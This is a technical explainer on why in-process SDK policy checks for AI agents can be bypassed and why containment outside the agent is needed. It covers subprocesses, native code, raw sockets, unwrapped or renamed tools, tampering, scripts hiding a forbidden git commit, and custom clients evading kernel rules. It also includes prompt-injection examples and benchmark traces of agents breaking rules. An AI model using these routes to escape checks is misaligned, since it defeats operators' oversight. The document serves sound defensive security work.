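# Containing AI agents when SDK-level policy checks are bypassed

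## Where an agent's actions can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as database queries, file edits, emails or payments, and ordinary software carries them out. One way for organisations to enforce rules on these actions is through a software development kit (SDK), a library that developers build into the agent. Before each action, the library checks the action against a policy and either allows or blocks it.

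Policy checks in an SDK can only check actions that pass through the SDK, and a program has other ways to open a network connection or read a file. Security engineers therefore also set limits outside the agent's program, in the operating system, on the network or at the services the agent uses. A containment layer enforces limits of this kind. It restricts which files, networks, processes and credentials the agent can reach, whatever the agent's code does. How much any check can do depends on where it sits between a user's request and the effect in the world.

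### One request from start to finish

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions at runtime, describes an office worker who asks an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. Suppose the assistant runs on a company server and has two tools, one that queries the sales database and one that sends email.

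The harness is the software around the model that runs its loop, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the sales assistant would work in much the same way. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a schema for its arguments. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call.

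A tool call is a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. Here the model would first name the database tool and supply a query for the third-quarter figures. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own; other software has to read the request and act on it. That software is usually the harness, but Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs on its own machines. A server tool's results come back in the same response as the call, so the developer's program can detect the search only after it has happened.

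The database tool is a client tool, so the harness reads the call, parses the arguments and finds the function with the matching name. Just before running that function, the harness runs the SDK-level check, a policy check made by library code inside the agent's own program. Errico lists several points where developers can attach one. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, lets them register a handler that it invokes whenever a tool starts. In a custom agent, they can wrap each tool function in a second function that checks the call against the policy first. The query reads sales tables for someone entitled to see them, so the check allows it.

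In one of Errico's variants of the example, the agent has queried the customer table and then tries to email customer data to an outside partner. The user is allowed to read that table and to send email, so neither action breaks a rule by itself. Errico's policy for this case denies any email to an address outside the company's domains once the session has accessed personal data. To apply it, the check needs the name of the tool, the recipient and a record of what the agent has already read, all of which are available inside the agent's program. A policy in AARM can allow or deny a call, change its parameters, hold it for a person's approval, or defer it until more information arrives.

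Suppose the report is going only to the leadership team, so the check allows the email and the mail function runs. The function is ordinary code, so it cannot access the disk or the network directly. It has to make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. It calls `connect()` to open a connection to the mail service and `write()` to send bytes over it. To read a file it would call `open()`, and to start another program it would call `execve()`. At this level, "email the sales report to the leadership team" has become a network address and a run of bytes. If the connection uses TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic, the bytes are also unreadable. This difference between what a low-level event shows and what the action means is called the semantic gap, and it limits every check that works at this level.

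The connection then leaves the server, passes through any firewalls and proxies the company has installed, and reaches the mail service. The service has no record of the conversation that led to the message. It receives the message with a credential, such as an access token, which it checks. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes this kind of test as a guard who wants a match between something he knows and something the requester possesses. If the token is valid and its permissions include sending mail, the service sends the message.

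The damage an agent can do therefore depends a good deal on what its token permits. In Errico's scenario, each tool runs with credentials that the user has delegated, so the mail service treats the request as the user's own. He warns that developers often grant far more access than a task needs, and gives the example of a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's whole Google Workspace account. Anyone who subverts that tool also gains access to the company's mail and files. A database token that could only read the sales tables would limit the damage at the last step of the path, even if every earlier check had failed.

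The service's reply returns to the harness, which adds it to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. The sales report needs two calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in one turn.

### The four places in the AARM specification

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) names four places on this path where an operator can enforce a policy. Errico published the specification in February 2026 and now co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's AARM Working Group, which is developing it further.

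A check in the SDK has the most context because it runs inside the agent's program, where it can read the user's original words, the conversation, the agent's memory and, in some frameworks, the model's reasoning. It can cover any type of tool, including shell commands and raw database connections, if the developer routes each one through the check. According to Errico, it misses calls on paths that nobody instrumented, native code that the program invokes directly, and tools that someone adds later and forgets to wrap.

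A protocol gateway is a proxy server between the agent and its tools that handles the protocol they use, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The operator changes the address the agent sends its tool calls to, but not the agent's code. The calls are structured, so the gateway can check the recipient of an email or the text of a query, but it does not have the user's original request unless the application passes it along. It also cannot inspect traffic that takes another route. If the sales assistant's database tool connects directly to the database, the query never reaches the gateway. The operator has to block such routes on the network, or tools can bypass the gateway.

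Such gaps can exist within one product. Codex sandboxes commands run through its own shell tool, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

Enforcement in the operating-system kernel works on system calls. On Linux, an operator can use eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel, together with the hooks of the Linux Security Modules framework. The check applies whichever library the agent's code used, and whether or not a tool call preceded the system call. An attacker needs a kernel flaw or a way to run outside the monitored environment to get around it. The main limitation is the semantic gap, meaning that the kernel lacks the context to interpret what an action does. A kernel rule can refuse a connection to a known bad address or block access to a sensitive file, but it cannot distinguish a sales summary from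 a customer list sent to the same mail service. Errico therefore holds that kernel enforcement alone cannot meet the specification, and recommends it as a backstop behind a check with more context.

Vendor integration is for agents that run on someone else's machines, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. The customer doesn't control the code, network or host, so the vendor has to provide the hook for checking the agent's actions.

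| Place | What the operator must control | What is visible there | Resistance to bypass, as Errico rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | The network between agent and tools | Tool calls and their parameters, for tools that use the protocol | High |
| SDK | The agent's code | Tool calls, the conversation, memory, sometimes reasoning | Medium |
| Operating-system kernel | The host machine | System calls, without their meaning or encrypted content | Very high |
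| Vendor integration | The policy only | Whatever the vendor exposes | Depends on the vendor |

The ratings in the last column are Errico's judgement, and he gives no measurements to support them. Each rating is also conditional. The gateway's rating of "high" applies only on a network that forces tool traffic through it, and the kernel's rating of "very high" applies only to processes that the operator monitors.

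The "medium" rating for the SDK is the hardest to accept. Errico's threat model treats the model and the harness as potentially compromised, yet he counts an SDK-level check, which runs inside the harness, as able to meet the specification alone. The rating seems fair, perhaps even harsh, for a model that misbehaves but keeps making tool calls in the ordinary way, but it looks generous for hostile code running in the same program. His deployment advice is more cautious than the table, since for self-hosted agents he suggests an SDK or a gateway as the main check with kernel enforcement behind it.

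### What a check has to guarantee

Computer security has an older and stricter standard for judging such mechanisms. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, Anderson (1972) considered large computers that people with different security clearances shared and programmed. He assumed that some user would write a program to attack the system from within. Computers at the time checked the memory references of users' programs but mostly suspended the check for the operating system, so an attacker needed only to get the operating system to fetch the data for him.

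Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which validates every reference that a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the user behind that program may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it governs cannot alter it.
- The system must invoke it always, for every program, the operating system included.
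- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, and so to satisfy themselves that it is correct.

The size limit came from experience with operating systems, which already ran to more than 100,000 instructions. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate anything that large. He described the mechanism as "a device to provide containment of programs in execution" and credited the ideas behind it to earlier work by Butler Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

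Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder named the second of those requirements "complete mediation", as it is still called. It means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They wrote that the rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also said designers should be wary of saving time by storing earlier decisions, because a stored decision can outlast the permission behind it. For example, if the sales assistant stores its user's permission to read the sales tables, and the user loses that permission by changing jobs at noon, the stored permission is wrong from then on.

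By this standard, an SDK-level check is not a reference monitor for the program that contains it. It shares that program's memory and privileges, so code in the program can skip it or rewrite it. A check in the kernel is much harder to skip or rewrite, but it does worse on size, since the Linux kernel is far larger than the systems Anderson had no hope of validating. All of that code belongs to the trusted base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Errico likewise lists the operating system, the network and the hardware among the things AARM has to trust. His table has no row for size, so a reader who compares only bypass resistance will miss this drawback.

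### Jailbreaks, injections, dependencies and outside agents

The sales assistant can depart from its instructions, or from its operator's control, in several ways that need separate names.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model act against the limits its developer trained it to keep. Prompt injection is text that an attacker gets into the model's input, through a user's message, a document or a tool's output, to override its instructions and steer its tool calls. One piece of text can be both, but an injection need not breach any trained limit. In one of Errico's examples, a PDF contains hidden instructions for the model to send its summary, including personal data, to an outside address, and sending summaries is the kind of task the assistant is meant to do.

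In a dependency compromise, malicious code reaches a program through a library, package or tool that the program relies on. For example, an attacker might add a few lines to the package that the mail function uses to open its connection. A third-party agent is one whose code the organisation using it did not write and usually cannot change. The sales assistant would be a third-party agent if the company had rented it from a software vendor instead of building it.

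## Which calls an SDK-level check can observe

An SDK-level check observes a call if the call passes through instrumented code before taking effect. Instrumented code is code that developers have changed so that the check runs first, usually by wrapping an existing function. A wrapper that logs an email after the mail function has sent it does not observe the call in this sense, because it can't stop the email.

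*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in detail. Its system, FORGE, wraps the functions that pass tool calls to tools in the agent frameworks LangChain, Langroid and Google's Agent Development Kit. It also wraps the request functions of `httpx` and `requests`, two Python libraries for contacting online services. When the agent reaches a wrapped function, the wrapper suspends the call and sends a description of it to a policy engine. The engine adds facts about the user's identity and the events that led to the call, then applies the operator's rules. A rule that denies the call overrides any rule that allows it, and if no rule applies, the engine uses a default. The wrapper releases the call only if the engine allows it.

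Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE will block every action its policy forbids if two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, which here means that every action the policy covers reaches a wrapper before it has any outside effect. The second is what they call faithful observation, which means that the facts given to the policy engine correctly describe the events, identities and dependencies the rules refer to. FORGE cannot ensure either condition by itself, because both depend on whether the developers wrapped the right functions.

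An SDK-level check can fail through a lack of coverage or through tampering. In a coverage failure, the check is intact and might well have refused the call, but it never runs because the call takes a route that has no wrapper. In a tampering failure, code in the same program alters the check, for example by changing the stored policy or the record of what the agent has read. Developers can fix a coverage failure by wrapping the missing route, but more wrappers do not help against tampering, because code that can alter one wrapper can usually alter the next.

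### What the check gains from its position

Despite these weaknesses, an SDK-level check has the advantage of context. In the earlier case of customer data emailed to an outside partner, context counted against an action that broke no rule by itself. It can also count in an action's favour. Errico gives the example of an agent that starts deleting database records. A check that has only the deletion command would probably refuse it, but one that also has the user's message, "clean up my test data", can allow it.

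FORGE uses this context by keeping a graph of events. In Palumbo and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to summarise an outside vendor's document, which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the document, then reads a sensitive internal file, then tries to email an external address. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in the graph, and draws a link wherever one event may have influenced another. The operator's rule denies an external email if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Since influence can pass through many steps, the policy engine follows the links backwards from the email until it reaches the vendor's document and the internal file, and then denies the email. The rule would allow the agent to send a report based only on public information to the same address.

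In a small test of this kind, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini leaked top-secret data in all five trials when its only protection was a warning in the prompt. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it leaked nothing in five trials and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. A broader test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection attacks, used an older model, GPT-4o. There, FORGE's main policy, whose rules use context, cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% across five rounds of 949 attacked runs each, but it also cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%.

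A check does not necessarily use the context available to it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of libraries for controlling agents, checks calls from a similar position. According to the May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit does not detect when individually permitted actions are harmful in combination. If the policy permits both reading the database and posting to Slack, an agent can read the customer list and post it to a public channel. Microsoft says it is working on policies that cover sequences of actions.

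### Calls that take another route

Errico's list of what an SDK misses included native code, uninstrumented paths and forgotten tools. Palumbo and colleagues similarly say that FORGE covers only actions that pass through wrapped functions, and they make no guarantee about anything else. Their examples of uncovered actions are raw socket writes, which send data over a network connection without using the wrapped HTTP libraries, and direct input and output by the agent's own code. In an appendix, they claim that wrapping `httpx` and `requests` ensures that actions "cannot bypass the monitor by routing around the framework". That is true only of actions that use those two libraries, so the paper's limitations section is a better guide to what FORGE covers.

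In the sales assistant from the previous section, an observed call can contain unobserved ones. The check approves the call to the mail function before the function runs. If a package inside that function then opens a second connection, the check doesn't run again, because its approval covered the whole function.

Native code can also bypass an SDK-level check. Many Python packages use compiled C or Rust code, which can make system calls without calling any Python function. A wrapper around a Python function cannot intercept those calls.

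A subprocess is a separate program that the agent's program starts, such as a file converter or a shell script. It has its own memory, and the wrappers in the agent's program do not apply to it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that a check may inspect a tool's parameters but not control the system calls that follow, so a child process started inside the tool can do more than the check approved. This matters most for agents with a shell tool, since one approved command can start any number of programs.

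A tool added later may lack a wrapper, in which case the check cannot observe its calls. Even with a wrapper, a tool can escape the rules. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a tool registered under an unexpected name bypasses rules that refer to tools by name. The check observes the call but fails to recognise it, which is a fault in the policy, not in coverage. Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses every tool the policy does not explicitly allow.

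Tool names are a weak basis for rules because different tools can have the same effect. Zheng and Yang (2026) note in *Continuity* that an agent could leak the same data by email, through a web request, in a browser, from a shell or through another agent. They argue that complete mediation has to cover all the routes to an effect, and a rule about one tool covers only one of them. The agent's final reply to its user can also be a route. Palumbo and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if FORGE had blocked every harmful call, but 0.2% of the AgentDojo attacks still succeeded under their main policy. These attacks worked through the agent's written answer, which FORGE did not check in that deployment.

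Even when FORGE observes a call, it can evaluate it using an incomplete history. Its graph is reliable only if each wrapped function records its events before anything else uses them. A function that starts several tasks at once may break this assumption, and the policy engine could then miss an event that should have changed its decision.

How much this matters depends on the agent. The sales assistant has two tools and no shell, so a careful team could list its routes to the outside world and wrap nearly all of them. A coding agent has to run programs that nobody listed in advance, many of which it has just written, and wrapping calls inside the agent's own program will not cover what those other programs do.

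### Sharing a process with the agent

Even if every route were wrapped, the wrappers could still be tampered with, because FORGE runs them inside the agent's program. Palumbo and colleagues describe their enforcement layer as entirely outside the agent, but by "agent" they mean the model and its decisions. The policy engine verifies the user's identity itself, so the agent's program cannot forge one, but the program still has to ask for a decision and obey it. The paper therefore lists the wrappers as trusted components, and its guarantee excludes any policy that permits changes to the policy or to the state of the process. A tool that ran model-written Python inside the agent's process could make such changes, so an operator who allowed that tool without further limits would lose the guarantee.

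Zou and colleagues go further in criticizing Microsoft's toolkit, saying that its agents and policy engine share a single trust boundary, meaning they run in one process with nothing to protect either from the other. Because their AgentKernel is a rival design, this claim is worth comparing with what Microsoft has published.

The limitations page for Microsoft's toolkit classes it as "application-layer middleware", not isolation by the operating system or the hardware. It recommends a separate layer of containers, network policies and access management to catch escape attempts. The April announcement (Microsoft, 2026) made a broader claim, that the toolkit's policy engine "intercepts every agent's action before execution", and compared it to a kernel for AI agents.

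The page's details suggest that the agent and the policy engine share a process, though the page does not say so outright. The simplest installation it shows is a few lines of Python that import the policy evaluator into the developer's own program. It also says that in a single-process deployment the evaluator's running time, under 0.1 milliseconds, is all the time the check adds, which would be hard to achieve if each call had to travel to another program. According to the limitations page, the "execution rings" and sandbox boundaries that the threat model lists among the toolkit's protections are not isolation by the operating system.

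Zou and colleagues' criticism therefore seems right for the toolkit as first installed, but it would be unfair to a deployment that follows Microsoft's advice and adds the outer layer. The toolkit can intercept only the actions that reach it, so the phrase "every agent's action" needs the same qualification as FORGE's claim about HTTP libraries.

Microsoft also documents that if a developer imports the toolkit but loads no policies, it allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". If an error occurs during evaluation, the toolkit refuses the action.

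### What three frameworks provide by default

Developers often rely on whatever protection their framework includes. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK against six principles: a policy gate between planning and action, limits on each session's tools, validation of what the agent writes to memory, checks at every internal boundary, authenticated messages between agents, and monitoring for anomalies. Two raters scored each framework on each principle, using documentation, source code and published security studies, and a third helped settle disagreements.

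None of the three frameworks met any principle by default. Developers could switch on or configure a mechanism for five of the six principles in the OpenAI Agents SDK, four in LangChain and one in AutoGPT. For the policy gate, LangChain had callbacks and the OpenAI SDK had optional guardrails, while AutoGPT passed the model's plans straight to execution.

The audit recorded whether a mechanism existed at one point in time, not how well it worked. Some scores are also harsh. The OpenAI SDK failed on memory because it has no memory layer of its own to protect. Hossain and colleagues then built a policy gate for a LangChain agent and tried 100 forbidden tool calls. All of them succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it. This is good evidence that a missing check matters and is easy to add. But every attack was a tool call, so the test did not cover calls that take another route.

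### A forbidden commit inside a script

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *ActPlane*, which enforces rules for agents in the Linux kernel, and compared it with checks on tool calls. Each rule specifies a source (such as the agent's process), an operation (such as running a command or writing a file) and a response. The response can be to block the operation before it happens, end the process just after it, or allow it and send the agent a reminder. A rule can also include a condition about earlier events and a written reason, which the agent receives when the rule takes effect.

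ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses so that its rules can include conditions about earlier events. The labels spread when one process starts another, or when a process reads or writes a file. For example, a process that reads a password file acquires that file's label, and a rule can then stop the process from connecting to an outside address.

A privileged process loads the operator's rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot weaken them. The agent may add its own rules as it works, because it has often just read the project and can work out which command "run the tests" refers to. Zheng and colleagues treat these added rules as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes, and do not rely on them if the agent is compromised.

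One of the rules comes from a real project written in the Go programming language. It forbids the agent to commit code (record a change in the project's Git history) unless the tests have passed since the last edit to the source files. Suppose a coding agent edits a source file, then writes a script that builds the program and ends with `git commit`. Later, without having run the tests, it runs the script by name.

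An SDK-level check observes all three of the agent's tool calls: an edit to a source file, the creation of a script, and a shell command that contains the script's name. None of these calls is a commit, and a filter that searches shell commands for `git commit` will find nothing. The commit happens inside a subprocess, after the check has approved the command that started it.

A stricter check could have found `git commit` in the script when the agent created it. But creating the script broke no rule, and running it would have been fine if the tests had passed in the meantime. The check could instead read the script just before it runs. This would work here, but a script could call another script or a compiled program, and no check can reliably predict what an arbitrary program will do by reading it.

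At the kernel level, the agent's process starts a shell, which inherits the agent's label, and the shell runs `git commit`. ActPlane has no record of a successful test since the last edit, so it ends the `git` process and tells the agent that it must run the tests before committing. The agent can then run them and try again.

The kernel-level check can also miss commits, because its rule matches programs called `git`. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom-built Git client would not match. The kernel could still detect that client's file writes and network connections, but it would not identify them as a commit.

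### ActPlane's benchmark

Existing benchmarks mostly test whether a guard makes the right decision about a tool call. Zheng and colleagues built their own to test indirect routes, using 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects. Twenty of the rules concern a single event, such as deleting a protected file, and the other 18 depend on earlier events, such as whether the tests have run.

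For each rule, a Codex agent running on GPT-5.5 produced five traces, which are records of realistic coding work. The agent had the rule and the project's files but no information about the systems under test. Two of the five traces obey the rule while coming close to breaking it. The other three break it in different ways:

- In a direct trace, the agent performs the forbidden operation through a tool call.
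- In a script trace, the agent writes a script and runs it later, as in the example above.
- In a hidden trace, the operation sits inside a supporting file that the agent sets off through a harmless-looking command.

Of the resulting 190 traces, 114 break a rule and 76 do not. Zheng and colleagues replayed each trace under five systems and let the tested agent take up to five more steps to see whether it would correct itself. A prompt filter asked a language model to allow or block each tool call. A pattern filter matched tool calls against fixed text patterns, like the hooks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. FIDES, a research system, tracked the flow of information between tool calls. The last two systems were ActPlane and a version of it that blocked actions without giving reasons.

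A language model then judged each outcome. The outcome was correct for a rule-breaking trace if the system intervened and the agent resumed obeying the rule, and for an obedient trace if the agent finished its work without wrongful interference. The table gives the results with the open model Qwen3.6-27B as both the tested agent and the judge.

| System | Where it acts | Right outcomes, all 190 traces | Violations corrected, of 114 | Wrongful interventions, of 76 |
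|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern filter | Tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | Tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without reasons | Kernel | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | Kernel | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The detection rate is a better measure of what a check can observe than these scores. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and the three tool-level systems detected between 34% and 40%. The five systems performed about equally well on direct traces. They differed on script traces and differed most on hidden ones, where the tool-level systems detected almost no violations.

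Detection and correction need separate figures. The version of ActPlane that gives no reasons detected 75.4% of violations, almost as many as the full system, but agents corrected themselves after fewer than a third of those detections. With reasons, they did so after 97.7% of detections. Much of ActPlane's lead in the table therefore comes from giving reasons, which an SDK-level check could do just as well. Its lead in detection comes from its position in the kernel and its record of earlier events.

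A check outside the kernel can also keep that record. Zheng and colleagues say that the tool-level systems did badly on rules about order because they kept no lasting record of what had happened. The benchmark did not include FORGE, whose wrappers report each event to a separate service that keeps such a record. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to block a coding agent's `git push` until security scans had covered every recent edit. A check like FORGE might have closed part of the gap on rules about order, but it would still have missed a commit made by a subprocess.

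The benchmark's designers also built ActPlane, the winning system, and they chose the script and hidden families because tool-level checks were likely to miss them. Each of the three violating families supplies a third of the violations, so a system that caught every direct violation and nothing else would score 33%. The tool-level systems' scores of 34–40% therefore largely reflect how many indirect traces the designers included, not the share of violations that such checks would catch in ordinary use. No family was designed to test ActPlane's blind spots, such as the custom Git client.

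The traces also replayed prepared work, with no attacker who could adapt to the defence. Using a model as judge is a smaller worry. Zheng and colleagues reviewed the judgements the model had flagged as doubtful, plus 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with all of them. A second run with a DeepSeek model produced the same ranking, with ActPlane at 77.4%.

ActPlane wrongly intervened in nearly a quarter of the obedient traces (18). Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of these interventions to overly broad rules, which another model had written from the projects' instructions. The version without reasons had only one wrongful intervention, a difference they do not explain. The tool-level systems did worse, with 24 to 28, but an operator using ActPlane with rules of this quality would still have to expect many interruptions.

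Detection rose to 94.7% after the rule-writing model revised its rules once, using evidence from the violations they had missed. Zheng and colleagues tested the revised rules on those same traces, so the result shows that operators can repair a bad rule but does not predict how well the rules would work on new cases.

All three violating families test the check's coverage. The agent does not alter the check in any of the 190 traces, so the benchmark does not measure tampering.

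## The argument for a containment layer outside the agent

SDK-level checks have gaps, but a gap in one control does not by itself show that an operator needs another. The operator might close the gap, or might run an agent that has no way to use it. The case for a containment layer rests on five premises, and each of them is open to objection:

1. To do harm, an agent has to use a resource outside its own program, such as a file, a network connection, another process or a credential.
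2. An SDK-level check binds only the calls it observes.
3. Some agents now in use can make calls that their check does not observe.
4. No repair inside the agent's program closes this gap against code that runs with the same privileges as the check.
5. A layer that controls the resource can refuse the call without the agent's cooperation.

Therefore, if an agent can make harmful calls that bypass its SDK-level check, the operator needs a layer outside the agent's program to be able to refuse them. This argument does not show that every agent needs such a layer, that the layer will refuse the right calls, or that it makes the SDK-level check redundant.

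### Harm that needs no outside resource

The claim that harm needs an outside resource is false if harm includes everything an agent might do wrong. An assistant can give a customer dangerous medical advice without opening a file or misusing a credential. A containment layer could cut the connection that carries the reply, but it cannot separate bad advice from good, and blocking every reply would make the agent useless. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the point where an agent's machine exchanges data with the outside world, excludes from its scope harmful text in the agent's replies to its own user.

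The premise therefore has to cover only harms that work through files, networks, processes and credentials, such as theft, deletion or an unauthorised payment. For a rough idea of how many rules concern such resources, Zheng and colleagues' survey, made before they built ActPlane, is useful. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents, and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Of these, 17% concern only reasoning, communication or style, such as an instruction to explain a change before making it. Another 38% depend on what a file contains. The remaining 45% concern operations, and a check in the kernel could enforce them, 29% from a single event and 16% with a record of earlier events.

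These figures count all rules equally, so a rule about naming variables counts as much as one about leaking passwords. They are little help in estimating the share of serious harm a containment layer could prevent, but they do show that it could not enforce an operator's whole policy. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) makes a similar distinction between structural integrity, which constraints on the system can secure, and semantic safety, which it leaves largely to the model. The paper supports this distinction with argument and leaves prototype tests to future work.

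### Training the model to obey

Almost by definition, a check constrains only the calls it observes. A critic can accept this and still deny that it matters, because a well-trained model would follow the rules even in calls the check doesn't observe.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) write in *Airlock* that alignment training and injection detectors reduce the risk of violations but offer no deterministic guarantee. This matters when an attacker can keep trying. If a model resisted 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Enforcement outside the model avoids this problem because, as Palumbo and colleagues say of FORGE, it does not require the model to recognise an attack.

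Training also doesn't protect against a compromised dependency, whose code runs without any decision by the model. The objection is therefore a good reason to train models well, but it applies at most to cases where the model itself goes wrong.

### Agents that cannot run code

The previous section gave evidence that some agents can make unobserved calls. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents run arbitrary code by design, which makes this ability almost unavoidable for them.

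Other agents do not need to run code, so an operator can remove the ability. If an agent has only a few fixed tools, with no shell or code interpreter, and every tool call passes through the check, there may be no unobserved calls. Octopus Deploy's *Sandboxing AI Agents* makes a similar argument. It distinguishes local agents, such as a coding assistant running with a developer's own credentials, from shared agents, which do specific tasks through tools that are ordinary web services. It favours sandboxes for local agents but argues that the word has little meaning for shared ones, because a business can secure the web services with its existing policies.

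*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design that would suit agents that can bypass SDK-level checks. It places the policy check between the agent's tool client and the service behind the tool, so the check receives each call before it takes effect and each response before it reaches the model. The data owner sets limits on what any agent may do, and each agent's own policy can only tighten those limits. Under the design's assumptions, the agent cannot choose its policy, fake its identity or bypass the check.

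This objection holds for some agents, including the sales assistant, which has two tools and no shell. A jailbreak or an injected instruction might make its model request almost anything, but every request must be a call to one of those two tools, and the check inspects calls to both. As long as neither tool can run code hidden in its arguments (some databases can start programs or write files on request), the model can't cause harm except through calls that the check inspects. The argument in this section therefore gives an operator who worries only about the model no reason to add a containment layer.

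Removing the shell stops the model from executing code, but a compromised package in the harness can still run code with all the program's privileges. Securing the sales database would limit what the package could read there, but the package could still send an outside address any data the assistant had already fetched. An operator could instead try to vet every package, which is realistic for a small program with few dependencies but much less so for one that imports a large agent framework.

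The argument therefore applies to a coding agent under either threat, but to the sales assistant only if the operator doubts the code the assistant runs on.

### Hardening the check, or moving it

An agent that can replace a policy check can also replace the tools that verify it, if those tools run in the same sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains groups of AI agents that share full administrator access inside a sandbox, therefore has a server outside the sandbox compare the files and their change times with a baseline from the start of the session. The program could instead regularly compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the check's code and stop if the hash changes, but *Avalon-M1* rejects this as circular because the tools that compute the hash also run inside the sandbox.

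Formal verification does not solve the problem either, because a proof that a policy core makes correct decisions is of little use if other code in the same process can replace the core. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language with a verified core, separates the agent from the policy by object identity within one Python process and acknowledges that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

Microsoft's toolkit has the same weakness. According to Microsoft's *Architecture*, the toolkit's enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter, as it is for LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Microsoft advises adding containers, which limit what hostile code can reach, but the toolkit runs inside them with that code.

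The premise applies only to code with "the same privileges" as the check, so it does not rule out running a tool's code with fewer privileges, even in the same process. A developer can do this with WebAssembly, a format whose runtime lets code use only the functions that the surrounding program gives it. However, this protects the check only from code inside that runtime, which would not normally include the harness and its own packages.

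Moving the policy engine to a separate process is a better repair. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a proxy that runs in its own process between the model's client and the tool server. The agent cannot alter ARM's rules or records. But, like any gateway, ARM checks every call only if the operator blocks all other paths to the tools. The repair therefore works only as part of a containment layer, which is the measure this section argues for.

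### Agent Assembly's two questions

Agent Assembly is a system for governing AI agents, with SDKs for Python, Node and Go. Its *ADR 0002* (2026) records a design decision that followed a June 2026 audit. The SDK sent events through a trusted process, called the runtime, to a central gateway that decides on policy. The audit found that the only scan for passwords and keys on this path ran inside the Python SDK, and that the runtime forwarded whatever it received. If someone removed the scanner from the SDK, raw secrets would reach the gateway, which had only a narrower filter.

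The developers decided that the SDK is not a security boundary. The runtime now has to scan every event itself, whatever the SDK has already done, and any scan in the SDK is only advisory. Both scans use the same code, but the runtime's scan is authoritative because of where it runs.

Agent Assembly's *Trust boundaries* distinguishes between an SDK that reports falsely and an agent that bypasses the SDK. An attacker might, for instance, modify the SDK to label every message as already scanned, but the runtime does not recognise such a label and scans the message anyway. If the agent instead opens its own connection, the runtime receives no event, so its scanner has nothing to scan. Agent Assembly's *Threat model* associates the first problem with an agent that has a patched or outdated SDK, and the second with an agent that makes its own system calls.

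There is much better evidence that Agent Assembly can handle false reports than that it can handle missing ones. Its "bypass-resistance" test suite feeds events to the runtime and confirms that the runtime scans and redacts each one before passing it on. Every test starts with an event that has arrived, so the suite does not test what happens when an action produces no event.

When an agent skips the SDK's checks, Agent Assembly's *Three-layer defense in depth* relies on a proxy for outgoing web traffic and on eBPF programs in the Linux kernel. The proxy can block a request, but only if someone has routed that traffic through it. The documentation describes the kernel programs as observing an agent that evades the other two layers. They record which programs it starts, which files it uses and what it passes to a common encryption library. Agent Assembly claims that an action "has nowhere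 to hide" when all three layers are running. This looks too strong even as a claim about detection, because an agent that carried its own encryption code would not call the library functions that the kernel programs monitor. Containment also requires a layer that can refuse the call, not just detect it. To get that from Agent Assembly, an operator would have to close every network route except the one through the proxy.

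### Refusing without the agent's cooperation

A control can be outside the agent's program and still work only if the program follows it. For example, operators often direct traffic to a proxy by setting an environment variable. Ordinary libraries use the proxy specified there, but hostile code can ignore the variable and connect directly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, presents a published scale for rating sandboxes from 0 to 4. The scale assigns 1 to arrangements that a process can ignore or route around, and 3 to limits that the kernel enforces and the process cannot undo.

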